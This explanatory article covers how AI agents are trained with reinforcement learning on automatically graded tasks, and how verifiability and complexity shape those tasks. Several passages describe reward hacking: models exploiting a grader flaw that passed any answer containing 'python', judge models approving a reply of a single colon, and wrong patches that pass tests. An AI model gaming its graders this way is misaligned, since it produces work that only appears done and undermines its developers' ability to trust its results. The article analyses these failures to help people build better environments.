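# Complexity and verifiability in training environments for AI agents

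## How AI agents are trained on graded tasks

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching or clicking, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic procedure scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

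Supervised fine-tuning, the older way to teach a model a skill, trains the model to imitate recorded examples of good work. Developers still use it, often as a first stage, but it is poorly suited to agents. A recording shows one path through a task and, as the practitioner's guide *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out, omits the consequences of every other action the agent might take. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* that recordings are expensive to produce and are limited to what people already know.

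Reinforcement learning needs only an environment to act in and a way to score the result, so it can use tasks that have no recorded demonstrations. In *WEAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 3,200 coding tasks from the histories of real software projects. They obtained usable demonstrations for only 2,304 of the tasks but could run reinforcement learning on all 3,200.

### One task and its parts

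Suppose a Python library's date-reading function crashes on 29 February. A builder needs several things to turn this bug into a training task.

The instruction is the bug report and a request to fix it. The starting state is the library's code from before anyone fixed the bug, in a container (a sealed, disposable copy of an operating system with the right software installed). The agent's tools are a command line and a file editor. A program called a harness connects the model to the container. It shows the model the history so far, runs the command the model writes, and adds the output to the history. Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one small model inside four such products, and the model's score on a standard bug-fixing test rose by 0.6 to 22.6 percentage points, depending on the product.

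An attempt, or rollout, is everything the model does from its first command to the change it submits. The model might open the file, reproduce the crash, edit two lines, run the function again and stop. It might also take steps that don't help fix the problem. *SWE-World* (2026) limits each attempt to 150 turns and 90 minutes.

The grader then runs two sets of tests on the code as the agent left it. The first set contains tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, for example one that checks that 29 February parses. The second contains tests that already passed and should still pass, to catch an agent that fixes leap days but breaks every other date. In WEAVE's tasks, the agent sees only the starting code and the instruction. The grader outputs a number as the reward, in the simplest case 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.

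A task is an instruction together with a starting situation and a grader. The environment is what the agent acts within: files, tools, simulated applications and the rules that determine how they respond. Practitioners use the words loosely. In interviews with 18 people in the business, published by the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain found that some people call a single container with one task an environment, while others mean a whole collection. The number of tasks per environment also varies. A simulated spreadsheet program can host hundreds, whereas a coding environment commonly holds just one, since setting up another repository takes little effort.

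### From scores to a changed model

A score is hard to learn from without knowing how well the model usually does on the task, because a reward of 1 is informative on a task the model nearly always fails but not on one it always solves. Some methods train a second model to predict the expected score and compare each attempt's score with that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that needs fewer computing resources. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training software compares the attempts' scores with one another. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random.

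Every attempt receives an "advantage", which measures how far it beat its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Say the model makes eight attempts at the date bug and two pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Other outcomes for a group of eight look like this:

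| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | – |

For each token the model wrote in an attempt, the training software then computes how to shift the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely in that context. It multiplies the shift by the advantage, combines the results over many attempts, and adjusts the weights slightly. Positive advantages make the model's choices more likely, and negative ones make them less likely. The software computes no shifts for text that tools returned, since the model did not write it.

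In the basic version of this method, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a pointless detour in a passing attempt as much as the line that fixed the bug, and it discourages a correct diagnosis in a failing attempt along with everything else. The method relies on a large number of attempts to correct for this. Detours occur in both passing and failing attempts, so their effects tend to cancel, while the effects of steps that decide the outcome do not.

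Details differ between laboratories. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained coding models at the Chinese company Xiaomi, subtract the mean and skip the division. This would give the two passes above +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. The researchers also point out that with a pass/fail reward, a clean two-line repair and a sprawling rewrite that passes the same tests receive identical advantages, so the comparison cannot teach the model to prefer the clean repair.

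### Groups with equal scores

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight attempts receive the same reward, so the mean is 0 if they all fail and 1 if they all pass. In both cases, every reward's difference from the mean is zero. The group therefore contributes nothing to the update, although it took just as much computing time as the others.

The chance that a group of attempts will all pass or all fail depends on how often the model succeeds. For a task with success rate p and a group of G attempts, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives this probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, which treats the attempts as independent. With eight attempts, the probability is about 10% at a success rate of one in four and 92% at one in a hundred. More attempts make mixed results more likely. In the same project, the model had failed 112 tasks four times out of four. With 16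 attempts at each, 70 of those tasks had at least one pass and one failure.

Training on WEAVE's tasks shows how groups of attempts with identical scores can limit learning. Each task bundles several linked changes to a program, four on average, and a strict pass/fail reward gives credit only if the agent gets all of them right. Most attempts by the small model in the experiment scored 0, as did the other attempts in their groups. Reinforcement learning with that reward raised the share of the 300 held-out tasks it solved from 9.0% to 9.7%, a gain of two tasks. With a reward that also gave credit for partial progress, the same model with the same number of attempts reached 12.7%, a gain of eleven tasks. These gains are small and appear to come from single training runs, so their sizes are rough, but their direction is consistent with the arithmetic.

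*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers rescuing an all-pass group by adding invented failures. The standard deviation is then no longer zero, so each pass gets a positive advantage, which grows as more failures are added. Performance does not improve as the advantage grows, because the invented failures contain no information about what the model did well. Many trainers instead discard uniform groups, as Dong and colleagues do, and practitioners look for tasks that the model solves some of the time.

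### Why a program does the grading

Training this way takes a very large number of attempts. Even the relatively modest WEAVE run made eight attempts at each of 3,200 tasks and went through the whole set twice.

3,200 × 8 × 2 = 51,200 attempts

Each of the WEAVE run's 51,200 attempts needs a grade. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a test of coding agents, employed three full-time annotators with programming experience to check verdicts on agents' work. They averaged one task an hour and worked at most eight hours a day. At that pace, grading every attempt would take one person 6,400 working days, which is more than 25 years, and would take the three of them about eight and a half years. The annotators weighed evidence with some care, and a hurried reviewer would be faster. But even at five minutes an attempt, grading would take over 4,200 hours, or two years of one person's full-time work, for one experiment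 on a small model. Four software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), and the WEAVE run produced 173 times that many attempts.

Hiring more reviewers speeds up grading only up to a point, because grades are needed throughout training. The WEAVE run updated the model 400 times, once after every 128 attempts, and later attempts had to come from the updated model. A standing team of 128 reviewers able to read unfamiliar code, each taking an hour per attempt, would need 50 working days to grade the run.

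Industrial runs are far larger. Dong and colleagues describe training on a mixture of coding and other tasks, with 1,568 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each. A single update therefore uses 25,088 attempts, about half as many as in the entire WEAVE run.

An automatic grader can run on many machines at once, but its speed still matters. SWE-Cycle's evaluator, a language model that inspects the code and runs checks on it, took 2 to 9 minutes per attempt on the simpler tasks. When Dong and colleagues added a language model to rank the attempts in each group by quality, their first version took around 2,000 seconds per group and noticeably slowed training, so they trained a replacement that took about 600 seconds.

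Somebody still has to decide what counts as a correct fix for the date bug and make sure the tests check for it. They do this once per task, which is part of the reason a single good task can cost hundreds of dollars. The grader then applies that judgement to every attempt, 16 times per task in the WEAVE run. It also repeats any mistake, and if it leaves ways to score well without doing the task, a model under training will find them.

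### From mathematics to office work

Training on graded tasks began with mathematics and code, because a program can check a final answer or run a test. OpenAI's o1, the model that began the current wave, trained on such problems, as did the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where one training step for a mid-sized model compared 16 written answers to each of 32 questions. Work on code repositories replaced the written answer with a long series of actions, and *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) has since applied the same group comparison to robots, with six attempts from each starting position. In Barber and Denain's interviews, mathematics and code were still the most plentiful domains, though one interviewee thought mathematics "might be shrinking". The growth was in office software tasks such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table or updating customer records, usually inside a simulated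 copy of a commercial product. Several interviewees also expected longer tasks that require the agent to use several applications before submitting anything. Some interviewees sell such environments and have an interest in the forecast, but it fits what buyers would want. These tasks are also harder to grade. In *The Training Grounds*, a taxonomy of training environments from March 2026, Hanchung Lee observes that single questions with checkable answers are the cheapest tasks to collect, while the most valuable tasks for teaching long stretches of work are expensive to build.

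Reinforcement learning requires a program that can tell good attempts from bad ones many thousands of times. Such programs are easiest to write for short tasks with one clear answer, but the work people most want from agents is long, loosely specified and can have many good outcomes. The question is whether this inevitably pushes builders towards simple tasks, or they can build complex ones that a program still grades correctly.

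## What makes a task verifiable

Verifiability is the degree to which a program can judge correctly, quickly and cheaply whether an attempt at a task succeeded, without human review. A task can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

A grader makes two kinds of error. A false pass rewards bad work: the tests for the date bug might accept a function that handles 29 February 2024 and crashes on every other leap day. A false fail rejects good work, for instance a sound repair whose error messages differ by one word from what the tests expect. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, combine the two rates:

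J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

J is the average reward for good attempts minus the average reward for bad ones. If a grader passes 10% of bad attempts and fails 20% of good ones, good attempts average a reward of 0.8 and bad ones 0.1, so J is 0.7 and the training signal is 70% as strong as a perfect grader's. The model learns nothing when J is 0, because good and bad attempts get the same average reward, and training makes it worse when J is negative.

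The formula assumes that errors are random, and some models tolerate many random errors. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage, because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues added a flaw to a grader for arithmetic tasks so that the word "python" triggered a pass. Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When the same flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

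A check can have a low error rate on ordinary work and still fail when a model optimises against it. Checks also need to be fast and inexpensive, since a training run needs tens of thousands of grades. They should be repeatable too, so that the same attempt earns the same score every time. A date test that reads the computer's clock can pass in February and fail in March, and a language model acting as grader can score the same attempt differently from one run to the next.

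Improving one aspect of verifiability can harm another. Extra tests reduce false passes, but they take time to run and may be wrong themselves. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the repairs wrongly rejected the known correct solution.

### Kinds of check

The table lists the main kinds of check, roughly from the firmest to the loosest.

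| Kind of check | What the grader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Checks every logical step | Is this proof of the Riemann hypothesis valid? |
| Answer key | Compares the final answer with a stored one | Is the answer 204? |
| Tests | Runs the submitted program on chosen inputs | Does 29 February 2024 parse? |
| End state | Inspects files or records after the agent stops | Does the customer's record show the new phone number? |
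| Measured result | Computes a quantity to make larger or smaller | How small a hexagon can hold 11 hexagons of side 1? |
| Rubric with a judge model | Has a language model score listed criteria | Does the reply tell the patient when to seek urgent care? |

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a program that does this checking. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody could have read it overnight, but the next day the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Compiling the files took 52 hours on a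 20-core machine (Schiller, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, 2026). Checking the exported proof, which is about 62 gigabytes, took the fastest checker 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A proof checker does not check whether the formal statement means what people intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities compared Alpöge's theorem with a statement that experts had vetted. Collections of problems for testing AI provers are often not checked as carefully. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 398 machine-confirmed faults in five widely used collections and their variants. Some theorems were trivially provable because their assumptions contradicted each other. Lean's arithmetic can also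 change a problem without anyone noticing, because subtracting natural numbers in Lean makes 2 − 3 equal to 0. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, appeared to pass only because of a bug in Lean that has since been fixed.

Answer keys mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because one answer can take many forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based comparison on mathematics accepts on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers, but the answers it accepts are almost always right. Tests tend to err by accepting incorrect work. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug fixes, an attacker making repeated attempts found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests.

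An end-state check can be too narrow and reject correct work. A speaker at AI Engineer, a conference series, describes a check that accepts a phone number in only one format, although the instruction doesn't specify any. Two Anthropic models, Haiku and Fable, both score 20% on the task. Haiku makes real mistakes, but the speaker says Fable gets the task right 80% of the time and loses credit for its choice of format. Judge models more often make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In one study in the survey, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems, and researchers have got some judges to approve a reply consisting of a single colon.

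These are only tendencies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it compares and who built it than on its type. The order in the table is approximate for the same reason. For example, the side length of a hexagon is a more reliable check than a carelessly written set of tests.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

The best-known account of why verifiability matters for training comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and calls this asymmetry of verification. The "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

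- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Fast:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable:** the grader can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the score tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** the score ranks solutions instead of just separating right from wrong.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* makes a similar claim with a shorter list of requirements. The environment must be resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and able to reward each attempt automatically. Wei's list omits resetting, which matters a great deal for agents because an agent that has emailed a real customer cannot return to the state before the email.

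Neither list covers a model that optimises against the check. Low noise is the closest criterion, but a score can track quality well on ordinary attempts and badly on the attempts a model makes after long training on that score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows why objective truth matters: where people disagree about what is right, no grader with fixed verdicts can be perfectly accurate, because either verdict contradicts somebody.

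Wei's examples show that a task can have some of these properties without having all of them. A hard sudoku may take a person an hour to solve, but a program can check a finished grid in a tiny fraction of a second. The program needs no stored answer, since it only confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. Continuous reward is the only doubtful property, because the program can count correct rows, columns and boxes, but a grid with 25 of the 27 correct may still be far from the solution.

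Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no asymmetry between solving and checking, since the obvious way to check the sum is to add the numbers again. The task is still very easy to grade, because a computer can do the addition almost instantly and without error. A trainer cares about how many resources the check takes, which is separate from whether the check is easier than the task.

A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but Wei thinks any layperson can quickly check that it works. This is true of what appears on the screen, but posting one photograph doesn't show whether the site could handle a million visitors at once or whether a stranger could read private messages. Training also needs a program to do the checking, so someone must decide what to test and write a script that clicks through the site.

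Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A grader can fail the essay after finding one false sentence, but has to check every sentence before passing it. This shows only that the essay is accurate. Whether it is well written is a matter of taste, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates factual outputs from aesthetic ones on the grounds that aesthetic ones are hard to measure objectively.

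The diet is the worst case. Wei's example, eating only bison and broccoli, takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population. A true answer exists, but the tests are expensive, their results are noisy, and faster computers would not help much. A builder could reward a quick substitute, such as lower cholesterol after six weeks, but would then pass some diets that do harm later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could check its long-term side effects.

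### What preparation changes

Wei also points out that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. Kim explains in *Rethinking Verifiability* that, without an answer key, checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem with a single numerical answer is almost as hard as solving it, because the checker has to derive the number. With a key, the checker only has to compare two numbers. Tests also make code easier to check, since running them is much quicker than reading someone else's program and working out whether it is right. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but somebody still has to look up the obscure ones.

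Verifiability is a property of the whole task, including its grader. For example, the task "Fix the crash on 29 February" is laborious to check without tests, but good tests make checking quick.

Preparing answers or tests in advance requires someone who knows the answer, or at least what to test for, and that person can get it wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, were faulty. The trained model also has no answer key when it meets a new problem. It may then have to write its own tests from the instruction, which Kim describes as a weaker form of checking.

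### Is checking easier than doing?

Many people believe that checking work is generally easier than doing it, and computer science seems to support this. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is thought to be one of them.

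The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this argument relies on a biased selection of examples. A problem belongs to NP because its solutions are easy to check, so these problems show only that checking is easier than doing *when checking is easy*. As a counterexample, Wentworth gives the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. This is trivial to do, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

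One reply is that nobody has to accept every program they are given. A customer who wants a program that halts can send back one that is hard to judge and ask for a clearer one, just as someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall can reject a pile of 6.0000001 inches and ask for more sand. In the debate that followed, participants pointed out that rejecting unclear cases is not enough if the checker must be right about every possible input, or if an adversary is choosing inputs to fool it.

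No method can decide in general whether submitted code will ever finish, so graders can set a time limit. If the code is still running after, say, a minute, the testing software stops it and records a failure. This makes the check easy, but it wrongly fails correct code that needs two minutes.

A builder can also make a task easier to verify by requiring the agent to submit evidence with its work. For example, there is no known quick way to confirm from a large number alone that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the agent must also submit the primes, the checker can quickly confirm that both are prime and that their product is the number. A formal proof works the same way, because its writer has to supply every step.

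Claims about every input are harder to verify. "This function reads dates correctly" covers all dates, and a grader could try all 73,049 days from 1900 to 2099 if it had the right answers to compare with. No complete list of cases exists for "this website has no security holes". Finding one hole doesn't show that there are no more, although a hole is easy to demonstrate once found, and the demonstration helps whoever has to fix it. Ordinary tests have the same weakness, because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to include.

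Resistance to adversarial solutions matters even more in training, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever passes the grader. Training therefore amounts to a search for the grader's mistakes, even if the model does not intend to cheat. A grader accurate enough to grade honest programmers' work may be too weak to train a model.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) directly measures whether AI models can check proposed answers more easily than they can find answers. It counts the tool calls that each task took on difficult web-search questions. Checking took fewer calls on most question sets, and the advantage grew with difficulty.

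In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models judge their own and each other's answers on nine sets of problems. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model solves half the problems and 70% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were larger on sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the sizes of the gains are out of date, but newer models will still need to know a fact to check it.

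Matrix multiplication also showed low gains, although there is a well-known shortcut for checking a product. Lu and colleagues explain the low gains by saying that no such shortcut exists. The checker multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of 0s and 1s, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Ten repetitions leave less than one chance in a thousand of missing the error. A language model asked to judge a product may not use this method, but a builder writing a grader can look it up.

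### Is it really a law?

Alperen Keles argues that training depends on verifiable *progress*, not only on answers that are easy to check. For example, multiplying the proposed prime factors of a large number checks them at once, but a wrong answer gives no hint of how wrong it is, so Keles doubts that a model would learn to factor through practice. Every attempt in a group would score 0, leaving nothing to compare.

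Wei's continuous reward criterion partly addresses this, and the law applies only to solvable tasks. But the solvability condition makes the law hard to refute, because if AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can always say that the task was unsolvable.

Part of the law is nearly true by definition. Wei equates being able to check solutions with being able to create a reinforcement learning environment. If "easy to train" just means that a developer can run reinforcement learning on the task, the law only restates that equivalence.

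As evidence, Wei notes that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that benchmarks that are subjective, slow or noisy to grade "would struggle to become popular". This weakens the evidence considerably, because if researchers mostly adopt benchmarks that are easy to check, most solved benchmarks will be easy to check whatever the reason for the progress, and nobody will have a good record of progress on those that are hard to check.

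Experiments that change only the grader are more informative. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, a coding model scored 20.8 after training with clean tests. When random errors reduced J to 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 if most were false passes. Worse checking causes worse learning, but hardly in proportion. One model lost four points when 40% of the rewards were reversed, while another lost nearly everything because of the "python" flaw. In another study, a far more accurate answer checker raised scores by only 0.8 points. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None examined grader errors in agent training.

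For a fixed task, better graders tend to produce better models, provided the model sometimes succeeds. Wei and Karpathy go further and claim that verifiability explains why AI is so much better at some kinds of work than others. To test that, people would have to score checkable and uncheckable work by the same standards over several years. Work that is easy to measure also gets more money, data and attention, so they would have to separate those effects from the effect of the graders.

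## What makes a task complex, and how that differs from difficulty

A task is complex to the extent that it involves many steps, many acceptable outcomes, unstated requirements, changing circumstances or delayed effects. Its difficulty for a given model is how rarely that model succeeds at it. A task can therefore become less difficult as models improve while remaining just as complex. Writers on AI agents often conflate the two. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists complexity and verifiability as separate properties of a task, but defines complexity as the task's inherent difficulty. *OmniaBench* (2026) describes complexity using eight "difficulty factors", such as ambiguous requirements and inconsistent information.

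Trainers have a practical reason to keep them apart. A model learns nothing from tasks it always solves, so trainers need a steady supply of harder ones. If harder always meant more complex, those tasks would tend to be harder to grade as well. But a task can be hard without being complex:

| | Most people can manage it | Most people find it hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Change a customer's phone number | Solve an olympiad mathematics problem |
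| **Complex** | Plan an office move | Choose the route of a new freeway |

An olympiad problem is difficult, but it fits in a few lines, and anyone with the answer key can grade a numerical answer in seconds. Planning an office move takes no rare talent, but there is no answer key for the plan, because its quality depends on the lease, the internet installation, who needs quiet, and how the staff feel about their new desks three months later.

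### How people measure difficulty

The most direct measure of difficulty is a model's pass rate. Turing, a company that sells training environments, uses it to sort the tasks in *TimeGrid*, its simulated calendar application. A task is easy if the model passes more than two-thirds of eight attempts, and hard if it passes a third or fewer. Turing also counts a task as hard if the median attempt takes more than 80 steps, which is a measure of complexity. A long task that the model always passes is therefore both easy and hard by these definitions.

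Another measure is how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR uses it to define a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Human time predicts average success well, but it predicts success on a particular task much less well. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

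*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from which of 26 AI models solved each one. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, but tasks that take 5 hours were much harder than tasks that take 30 minutes, even though the first gap is a fifteenfold increase in time and the second is tenfold.

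### The ingredients of complexity

Length alone adds little complexity. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could take one each. Complexity grows when steps depend on one another. In an office move, the lease fixes the moving date, which determines when the movers and the internet engineer must come. A grader that checks only the end result can still score such tasks accurately. *The Tool Decathlon*, for example, sets long tasks across 32 applications and checks the results by running programs. But one early mistake can ruin everything after it, and the final score doesn't show where the attempt went wrong.

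A single reference solution isn't enough to grade a task with many acceptable outcomes. A firm with 40 employees has an enormous number of workable seating plans, and a grader that compared each answer with one stored plan would reject all the others. A program can instead check rules, such as whether everyone has a desk and whether the payroll team has a door that locks. But plans that satisfy every rule can still differ in quality. If one plan is quieter but puts people farther from the kitchen, somebody has to decide how much each of those matters.

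Unwritten requirements make it hard to choose the grading criteria. The manager may never mention that personnel files must not sit in an open corridor overnight. A grader that ignores this requirement passes bad work, while one that enforces it penalises the agent for breaking a rule it was never given. *LHAW* (2026) studied long tasks with missing information and found that agents unsure of the expected output produced work that was correct under one reading of the task but did not fully meet the user's needs.

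*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such gaps by making the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks vague, or removing them, and grading every version against the original, complete task. Unclear goals cut the share of runs that completed the task by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points. Some of that 73-point fall comes from the benchmark's design, since the grader enforced rules that the agents could not always see, and nobody answered their requests for clarification. Even so, a grader that checked only for completion would have missed nearly all of the effect of unclear constraints.

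If the agent has to find information, the environment's builder does most of the extra work. The builder has to place the lease, the floor plan and the staff list where the agent can find them. Realistic environments also contain distractions, such as the outdated, duplicated and conflicting records in *AgentOmnia* (2026). The builder must make sure that the evidence still supports one answer, but the check on that answer can stay the same.

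Changing circumstances can make a reference solution out of date. If the landlord postpones the move by a week, the original plan is no longer right, and the grader has to apply the right version. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) keeps this manageable by testing two specified changes. In one, the agent receives an explicit correction to its information. In the other, an operation that should change something returns an inconclusive reply. An agent that gets such a reply when booking a van should check whether the booking went through before trying again, and a program can count the bookings afterwards.

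Attempts at a task are harder to repeat and compare when it involves other people, because colleagues forget to reply, bargain over desks and change their minds. The environment's builder can replace them with a script, which is repeatable but inflexible, or with a language model, which may respond differently to identical requests. With a language model, an attempt may score well because the simulated colleague happened to give a favorable response. The people affected may also be the only ones who can say whether the result is satisfactory.

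Delayed effects appear too late to be graded when the task ends. Nobody knows on moving day whether the new layout will help the teams work together. As with Wei's diet example, the grader has to use a substitute that can be measured right away, such as the distance between teams that often meet.

### Calendar Gym: harder, but just as checkable

An experiment with Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar service, shows that a builder can add one of these ingredients without making the result harder to check. The service has several users with different permissions and more than 25 tools for reading and changing their calendars. In a scenario from Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), the agent must give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when the instruction contained the calendar's exact identifier,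 and 41% of the time when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

The second version is more realistic, because people rarely know the internal identifiers of their colleagues' calendars. The agent has to look through Bob's calendars and work out which one the user means. Some agents took the first match without checking it, and others invented identifiers.

Turing's sample check for this permission is a short database query. It counts the records that make Alice a writer or owner of the calendar "bob-projects" and should return 1. The same query works however the instruction names the calendar, so the outcome remained as checkable as before even though success fell by more than half.

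The wording still needs care. Turing's short description of the scenario mentions only "access", but the sample query passes only if Alice has permission to edit. If the instruction also said only "access", an agent that let Alice read the calendar would fail the check because of an unstated requirement. The builder can fix this by adding "edit" to the instruction, and the agent would still have to find the right calendar.

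Turing has a commercial interest in showing that its environments challenge current agents. The comparison also covers only one ingredient of complexity, which is unusually easy to grade because the builder knows the hidden fact and can store it in the grader.

### Problems with no definite test

Some tasks have no hidden answer to store. Two papers from 1973 describe such problems, and they disagree about how far preparation can help.

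Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) compares well-structured and ill-structured problems. The first characteristic it lists for a well-structured problem is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with "a mechanizable process for applying the criterion". This is very close to what trainers now call verifiability. Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a family size and a budget, "which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2", but no test for whether a design is right. Many requirements emerge only during the work. For example, choosing a heating system makes the architect think about the coldest night of the year.

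Simon denied that there is a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Most problems start out ill structured, and somebody gives them structure before or during the work. An architect divides a house into parts such as the floor plan, roof and heating system, each with fairly definite requirements. The problem is then well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large". Builders of training tasks can divide work in the same way, but Simon warned that a later decision can undo an earlier one, so the finished design may violate a requirement it met earlier. Checking the parts separately is therefore not enough to verify the whole design.

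Rittel and Webber (1973) were more pessimistic. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, they called equations and chess puzzles "tame" problems and nearly all public policy questions "wicked" ones. They listed ten properties of wicked problems, several of which would prevent automatic grading.

Wicked problems have no stopping rule. A person solving an equation knows when it is solved, whereas a planner could always do better and stops when time, money or patience runs out. Answers to wicked problems are better or worse rather than true or false, and many people are entitled to judge them by different standards. No test of an answer is immediate or final, because the consequences continue for years and later harm may outweigh the early benefits.

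Rittel and Webber imagined a city that hires more police to reduce crime. Arrests go up, but so do offences. A supporter can point to the arrests, or argue that crime would have risen faster without the extra officers. A program could easily count arrests or offences, but neither count would show whether the policy worked.

The builder of a training environment can add what a wicked problem lacks. A turn limit acts as a stopping rule, a weighted list of criteria produces a verdict, and a cut-off date ends the wait for consequences. Simulation also removes one of the ten properties of wicked problems, that every attempt has lasting effects, because an agent can build a simulated freeway thousands of times. But each of these choices changes the task, and the model learns the builder's version. Rittel and Webber thought it morally objectionable "to tame a wicked problem prematurely".

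Their argument is strongest for public policy, where groups want incompatible things and nobody has the authority to settle the matter. An office move has some of the same features, but a manager can decide what counts as good enough. Simon's view that structure is a matter of degree fits everyday work better.

### METR's messiness score

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) tried to measure something close to complexity. They defined 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, including a changing environment, a resource that can run out, irreversible mistakes, real-time coordination with others, and scoring rules that the instruction doesn't fully explain. Two contractors and a researcher labelled software and machine-learning tasks, and each task's score was the number of factors present.

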